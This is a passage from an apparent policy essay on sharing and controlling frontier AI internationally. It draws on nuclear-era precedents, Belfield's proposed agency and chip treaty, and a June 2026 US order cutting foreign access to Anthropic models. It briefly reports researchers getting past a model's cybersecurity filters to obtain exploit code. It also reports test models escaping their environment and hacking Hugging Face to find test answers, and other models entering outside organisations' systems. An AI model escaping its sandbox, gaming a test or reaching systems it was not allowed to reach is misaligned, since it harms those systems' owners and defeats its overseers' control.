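Unlike Eisenhower's offer, O'Keefe's plan would bind the suppliers too. India complained in the 1950s that countries needing help had to admit inspectors while those with bombs did not. Under this plan, the United States would have to regulate its own AI companies before asking other countries to regulate theirs. This makes the plan fairer, but it also makes it harder to start, because the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took what GPPi calls a "staunchly anti-regulatory" line. The suppliers would also keep control of the chips, so poorer members would depend on their goodwill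 even if everyone followed the same rules.

### Why share, and what

O'Keefe treats the benefits mainly as a way to win support for regulation. Other people want to share AI for different reasons, and those reasons affect what they would share. Clare, Manning and Dennis identify three motives in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a longer report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Some people want AI to speed up economic growth in poorer countries. Others want countries to develop their own AI and have a say in its future. Leading countries may want to strengthen alliances, win markets from rivals or persuade others to adopt common safety standards.

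A leading country could share resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training. It could share access to finished models through subsidies or lower prices in poor countries. Or it could share the money made from AI, perhaps through a global fund that owns stock in AI companies.

Different motives call for different offers. A government that wants its own AI industry needs chips and trained people, which are also the hardest things for a supplier to take back. Hosted access suits a supplier that wants influence, but recipients may see it as dependence. Money gives the recipient the most freedom, and nobody can turn it directly into a more dangerous model, but it does little for a country that wants to take part in developing AI.

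Clare and colleagues also list reasons sharing might fail or do harm. Companies may refuse to give up profits, and governments may refuse to share models they consider strategic. Wider access could help people build biological weapons or help governments surveil their citizens. Rivalry between the United States and China may limit who gets access. Sharing might also be unnecessary, because markets are already spreading AI. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast.

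Free models are a serious problem for any offer with conditions attached, because a government has little reason to accept inspection in return for a model it could replace with a free download. The supplier has to offer something scarce, which at present means large numbers of advanced chips or models well ahead of the free ones.

### Belfield's agency and its chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes chips as a reward for good regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he calls for an International AI Agency with two tasks, like the IAEA. It would promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, and would develop safeguards and check that countries followed them.

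National governments would do much of the regulating. They would start by requiring developers to report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that would rise over time. Later they might require developers to assess the risks before training began and to pass independent tests before releasing a model. The agency would monitor these national systems and help harmonise them.

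Auditors could also look for unreported training runs, for example by sending a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with such a run. This would reveal far less than reading a ministry's requests to a hosted model, because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would provide leverage by allowing countries to import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their system of regulation. Each of these chips would have a unique identity number and an entry in a register, and auditors would check some at random, much as nuclear inspectors check stocks of material against written records.

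This is stricter than the IAEA's bargain, since the IAEA gave technical assistance to countries that accepted no safeguards. Belfield thinks it could work because so few companies make the important parts. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies that can do them.

The research proposals make demands on governments, while American policy has mostly made them on companies:

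| Offer | What the supplier gives | What it asks | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule (never enforced) | Larger chip allowances | Matching export controls, secure data centres | US Commerce Department | Loss of the extra allowance |
| American AI Exports Program | Promotion, faster licence reviews, help finding finance | American content and ownership, cybersecurity, no Chinese partners | US Commerce Department | Officials may ask for changes if too little hardware is American |
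| Qatar deal | Up to 300,000 chips | Secure access, checks on customers | Bureau of Industry and Security | No penalty announced |
| Chips for Peace | Chips and a share in AI's benefits | Regulation at home, joint export controls | Member countries | Exclusion from chips and data centres |
| Belfield's agency and treaty | Chips, research and shared benefits | A certified system of AI regulation | International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips |

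### Would an IAEA for AI work?

The idea of such an agency became popular in May 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis soon criticized the idea in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for Chatham House, a London think tank.

A common objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. In his September 2024 proposal, Belfield could point to regulation in the United States, the European Union and China, a growing network of government AI safety institutes, and regular international summits. But the American regulation he cited included a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

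But judging by nuclear history, governments could probably set up an AI agency without agreeing on the danger, though they would be unlikely to give it strong powers. In 1946 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, yet the talks on international control failed. When the IAEA began work eleven years later, most members had joined for equipment and training.

Another objection is that inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. Belfield proposes that they count chips and measure electricity instead. Frontier training sites may be too large to hide easily. He cites a projection that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

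This is a good answer for training the largest models, but a weak one for copying or using them. Belfield says his proposals would matter much less if better methods sharply reduced the computing that developers need. That requirement is already falling quickly, so if the threshold were raised, as Belfield expects, new models as capable as those the agency once monitored would be exempt. Stolen weights would need no training run and distillation would need a smaller one, so the agency might not know who was using a copy of an existing frontier model, even if it knew who was building the next one.

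Critics can also point out that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme, could not keep North Korea in the NPT and cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is. Belfield regards the nuclear system as a great achievement that took decades, and expects AI governance to grow as gradually. Inspections did help to expose Taiwan's first attempt at a bomb, which supports his view of the system. But the IAEA took five years from its founding to make its first inspection, and another 35 to approve the Additional Protocol. At that pace, developers would replace their best models several times before an AI agency made its first inspection.

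The biggest obstacle may be that buyers can deal directly with the United States, which is also what kept Eisenhower's fuel bank empty. Qatar can now get 300,000 chips directly from American companies without anyone certifying how it regulates AI. Belfield's agency would have nothing to offer Qatar unless Washington blocked sales to uncertified buyers, in which case American companies would lose money and the government would lose influence.

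### When the leader makes the offer

All these bargains depend on how much better the leader's technology is than the next best, and that advantage may not last. IFP says the United States has limited time to persuade countries to adopt its AI before they adopt China's, and Chinese open-weight models already compete near the frontier. Eisenhower faced a similar deadline in 1953, when his officials expected the Soviet Union to soon offer help with peaceful nuclear technology.

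The gap could also widen. If training costs reach hundreds of billions of dollars, as Belfield thinks possible, very few countries or companies will be able to afford them. A national project that pulled far ahead could then ask for much more in return for access. But other countries would have more reason to fear it, which would make its offer less valuable.

The two effects can cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from the leader's models and $8 billion from a rival's. To get the leader's models, it has to give up the rival's, and if the leader then cuts it off, it gains nothing. If the country sees a 90 per cent chance that the leader will keep its promise, the offer is worth an average of $9 billion a year. That is $1 billion more than it would get by refusing, so it will accept conditions that cost it up to $1 billion a year.

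Now suppose the leader pulls ahead until the rival's models are worth only $4 billion to the country. The country would accept conditions costing up to $5 billion if it trusted the leader as much as before. If its trust fell to 50 per cent, the leader's offer would be worth only $5 billion, and the country would again accept conditions costing no more than $1 billion.

The United States made its most demanding nuclear offer, the Baruch plan, while it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Eisenhower asked for much less after the United States had lost its monopoly, and within two years the Soviet Union had agreed to join the talks. Stalin had died by then and the Cold War had changed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a dominant country can't count on its lead to get its offer accepted.

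A leader could reduce suspicion by accepting some of the same limits as everyone else. It could open its own data centres to the auditors it wanted to send abroad, or give recipients a vote on how it used its most powerful models. Belfield thinks other countries would find his proposed joint project between the United States and its allies more legitimate than one run by a single government or by large companies. Clare and colleagues note that sharing can make losing the race look less bad, so it might also calm a rival that would otherwise race to catch up. Each of these steps would take away some of the control that made the leader's position strong.

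A leading country would find it easier to make such promises early, while it still needed partners and they could see whether it kept its word. It would also need to include its conditions from the start, since Canada at CIRUS and the United States at Tarapur both tried to add conditions later and failed. The American deal with Qatar runs through 2028, so if Washington later wants Qatar to regulate frontier AI, it will have to wait until the deal ends or change the terms partway through.

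## What recipients risk when they accept access without ownership

Recipients have as much reason as suppliers to worry about terms that change partway through. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users' access to the most capable American AI models for nearly three weeks. The order applied to allies as well as rivals, though nobody had accused the allies of breaking a promise.

### The June 2026 cut-off

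In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could have used it as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access, through Project Glasswing. By early June those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

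A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. The Commerce Department's order reached the company at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

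The letter gave little explanation. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic later connected the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

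This reason did not hold up well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic says the department's own AI testers also agreed that the filters were very strong.

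On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5, the more sensitive model. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, probably lost only an offer of access to Mythos in June, though some accounts list it among the organisations that lost the model itself. Early that month an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nobody had yet confirmed the agency's access. According to Techzine (2026), ENISA received Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, but not the newer version 5.1.

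Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them. Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions no foreign government, although the new filter also affected foreign customers.

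### Reactions in Europe

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). A European Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

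The Commission concluded that Europe needed more "technological sovereignty", roughly the ability to develop and govern technology on its own terms. Fortune (2026) cites official European figures showing that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI company. According to The Decoder, some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

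The immediate damage was small. Customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order would do far more harm to companies and ministries that had relied on a model for a year. Nothing in the June order suggests that the government would have acted differently if customers had relied on Fable 5 for that long.

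### Licensing by letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was uncertain. For foreigners inside the United States, the department had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them. But someone who sends Fable a question never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that users can still extract some of the technology through distillation.

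A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it. Even a strong legal case would not help a customer much, because such a letter takes effect at once and a lawsuit can take months.

The government had meanwhile begun to influence new releases. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in early July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls this "de facto licensing" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

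Conner's think tank firmly opposes the administration, and OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. But OpenAI itself disclosed the government's request, so the main evidence does not depend on Conner's politics.

By October the administration had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is basic for any recipient. A government that signs up for an American model today can't read all the rules under which it might lose access, whereas Turkey could read the agreement that governed its uranium in 1955.

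### Data centres in return for access

Leicht expected access to narrow even before the June order. Models that can find software flaws or help design biological weapons are too risky to sell to every customer, and easy access also makes distillation easier. Computing power is also scarce, and Leicht doubts that falling prices will solve this. A model as capable as Mythos may be cheap in a year, but its successor will cost more to run than Mythos does now. A country defending itself against users of the newest model can't rely on last year's model.

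Leicht's remaining reason is that once officials control access for security, they may use it to win unrelated disputes. Leicht writes that the Trump administration already threatens to withhold intelligence when trade talks stall.

Leicht forecasts that a new model will go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, nearly all of them American, and then to customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else will get limited products, and by the time they have full access, the next model will already be going through the same stages. ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 fits this forecast well, but Fable 5 fits it less well, since Anthropic released it to the public on the same day as Mythos 5. Strong filters may let developers sell most of a model's abilities widely while holding back only the dangerous ones.

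Leicht's remedy, trading cheap energy for guaranteed access, relies on the host's threat to cut the power if the company breaks its contract.

Suppose the company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If it broke its promise on opening day, it would put the whole $10 billion at risk. Four years later, the chips would be worth $1.4 billion. Even if the building had kept its value, the site would be worth only $4.4 billion, so the company would have less than half as much to lose. A host that wanted lasting protection would have to require the company to keep installing new chips, and to prevent it from shipping them home before a dispute.

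Cutting power to the data centre would hurt the host too. The host would lose tax revenue and the use of whatever it had built to supply the site, and any local hospitals or banks that relied on the data centre would lose service. It could also deter future investors. A host might therefore hesitate to cut the power, much as nuclear suppliers hesitated to cut off friendly countries.

The bigger weakness is that the company's own government may force it to break its promise. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it the same evening. Commercial contracts usually excuse a company from obligations that its government forbids it to meet. Having the machines in Europe would not have helped either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence even for transfers within a foreign country. A copy of Fable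 running in France would therefore have needed one.

Leicht expects American technology companies with billions invested abroad to lobby against any such order. The June cut-off is mixed evidence on whether lobbying would work. Anthropic, which reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, could not prevent the cut-off but negotiated an end to it in 18 days. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court, so companies on better terms with the administration might have more success.

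An agreement between governments would protect a recipient better than a contract with a company, but Congress or a president could still override it. The US government had promised to supply India with fuel for Tarapur until 1993, but Congress changed the terms in 1978. Access would be safe from Washington only if the recipient held a working copy of the model's weights, and the supplier would then have given up its control.

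The United States could promise allies 90 days' notice before cutting off access, except in a defined emergency. This more modest promise would be easier to keep, and 90 days would be enough for most users to move to another model if they had prepared one.

### A frontier model owned by many countries

A group of middle-sized economies could also build its own frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries outside the United States and China must otherwise either depend on foreign suppliers, who can withhold their best models or copy the countries' data, or avoid foreign models and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

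Pooling makes sense because training costs the same however many people later use the model. Ten countries that share one training run could each pay a tenth of what it would cost to do their own. The *Blueprint* also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who already work for American companies, so it represents researchers a partnership could try to recruit rather than those it already has.

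The shortage of chips is a harder problem. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the estimate in the *Blueprint*. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would help a great deal if they open on time. But the cost of competing is also rising fast:

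| Year | Projected cost of the leading training run | Projected cost of the leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

If these projections are right, a partnership that spent three years negotiating would have to pay almost seven times as much for its cluster as when it began. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to its AI computing sites, which would buy about one leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods can make up for some of the difference. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came close to the frontier with much less money but remained behind it.

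*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, adds a technical reason for hope. Developers used to need all their chips in one place, with more electricity than any single European site could provide. Newer methods of "distributed training" let data centres in several countries work on the same model. But nobody has yet shown that the most useful of these methods work at the scale of the largest frontier models, and they do not give Europe any more chips. Europe has about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and a large gap will probably remain in 2030.

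The two researchers also want a partnership for safety reasons. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then found three cases of its own models getting into the systems of outside organisations. Joining a partnership would give a country a say in how developers train and test such models, which it doesn't have if it only uses them.

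Members who have a say might not use it well, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. Experienced companies made these mistakes while competing with one another, and a latecomer trying to catch up would be under even more pressure to skip tests.

Urenco, the joint European enrichment company, is a partial precedent. It gave Western Europe a source of enriched uranium that did not depend on Washington, but A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs also came from it. Sharing a frontier model among ten countries would likewise give thieves more places to steal it from.

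### What sovereignty would ask of the supplier

American exporters could instead try to make dependence more acceptable. In April 2026 Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advised the American AI Exports Program to do this. The administration had argued that sovereignty meant using the best technology, and therefore buying American. Scanlon and Chilukuri thought few governments would accept that. In February delegates from more than 100 countries had adopted a declaration defining AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

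One proposal is subsidised "confidential computing", which lets a customer run a model on data that even the cloud company can't read. This would protect a ministry's secrets, but it would also hide misuse from the supplier, which could no longer use its logs as a safeguard. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5 and made it a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days, so it could investigate attempts to get past the filters.

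Scanlon and Chilukuri also warn against keeping everything at home. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, and local rules had limited the use of backups abroad. They argue that sovereignty should mean keeping services running in a crisis, wherever the machines are. This is a sensible way to prepare for missiles and fires, which any country that follows Leicht's advice and hosts a large data centre should consider. It does not protect against an order from Washington, because an American company would have to obey it in every country.

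They also suggest giving local companies a real part in each project. In Honduras, for example, the Californian company MeetKai worked through the state telephone company. Local partners would keep the skills and income they had gained if access were cut off, though they would still lose the model.

The proposal to include American open-weight models in the export packages deals most directly with the fear of being cut off. The recipient could keep running the model whatever happened to its relations with Washington. But it would have to accept a weaker model, and the United States would lose control and revenue.

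### The free alternative

Chinese developers already offer such models. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Soon afterwards the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes these launches as responses to the American order. The companies must have trained the models earlier, so the order probably changed their advertising more than their products.

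The best free models are now close to the best commercial ones. According to AKE's *China* (2026), independent evaluators in July 2026 ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among all model families on several benchmarks, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, estimated that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A year earlier the *Blueprint* had warned that the gap could grow as governments restricted releases, but it has not done so yet.

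This gap limits what a supplier can ask. Suppose that a country gains $10 billion a year from the best available model, and that this value doubles every year as models improve. A free model three months behind would then give it:

$10 billion × 2<sup>−3/12</sup> = $8.4 billion.

With a three-month lead, the commercial model is worth only $1.6 billion a year more to the country than the free one. The country will not accept conditions that cost it more than that, plus any extra expense of running the free model itself. The limit would rise to $2.9 billion with a six-month lead and $5 billion with a year's lead. Once the country has switched to the free model, the harm from being cut off is limited to the same amounts. A supplier with a three-month lead might get a promise to protect accounts and report misuse, but it could hardly expect a country to accept 20 years of inspections or give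 up its own AI industry.

The same gap matters more in cybersecurity, where even a short delay can be harmful because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw first. A supplier can therefore ask more in return for a model like Mythos than for one that drafts letters. That advantage may be brief, since Anthropic itself predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

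Free models also leave a country dependent in other ways. AKE notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, just storing them would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A country without enough chips would have to buy them, most likely from American companies and under American export rules. Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the cheap telephone equipment China once sold in Africa, which tied buyers to the companies that supplied the rest of the network. Downloaded models tie users less closely to their suppliers, because they can run on other companies' chips.

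China may also stop giving away its best models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to release basic models freely, review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public and the use of Chinese models over a network, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

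That would push foreign users towards hosted access, which Beijing could later restrict as Washington did. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. But a free model that was three months behind in December 2026 would be well over a year behind by 2028 if no better one followed.

### The case for accepting dependence

For most countries, depending on a foreign supplier may still be the best choice, because it is much cheaper than building a frontier model. At an assumed price of $200 a month per person, a government could give a million workers access to the best model for $2.4 billion a year. The $20.6 billion projected for one leading cluster in 2028 would buy more than eight years of that access, and a country building its own model would also have to pay for researchers, electricity and the next cluster.

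Access also brings benefits sooner than ownership. A hospital or tax office can start using a hosted model this month, while a joint European model is years away and might be out of date when it arrives. Sweden made a similar choice in the 1960s, when it settled on reactors that ran on cheap American fuel.

Having fewer frontier developers could also make the world safer. Each new developer adds another set of dangerous weights to protect and another company with a reason to hurry. The incidents of July 2026 involved models from two of the richest and most experienced developers. But if only a few companies in one country build the best models, that country's government gains great power over everyone else. The case for fewer developers is weaker the less other countries trust that government.

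A dependent country can at least prepare for a cut-off. ENISA uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). That protects it if one company fails, but the Commerce Department could tell both to cut off access. A tested open-weight model on the government's own computers would be a better reserve for pensions, hospitals and other essential services, and would cost far less than building a frontier model. It would not replace a model like Mythos, so the country would still depend on its supplier to find security flaws before attackers do.
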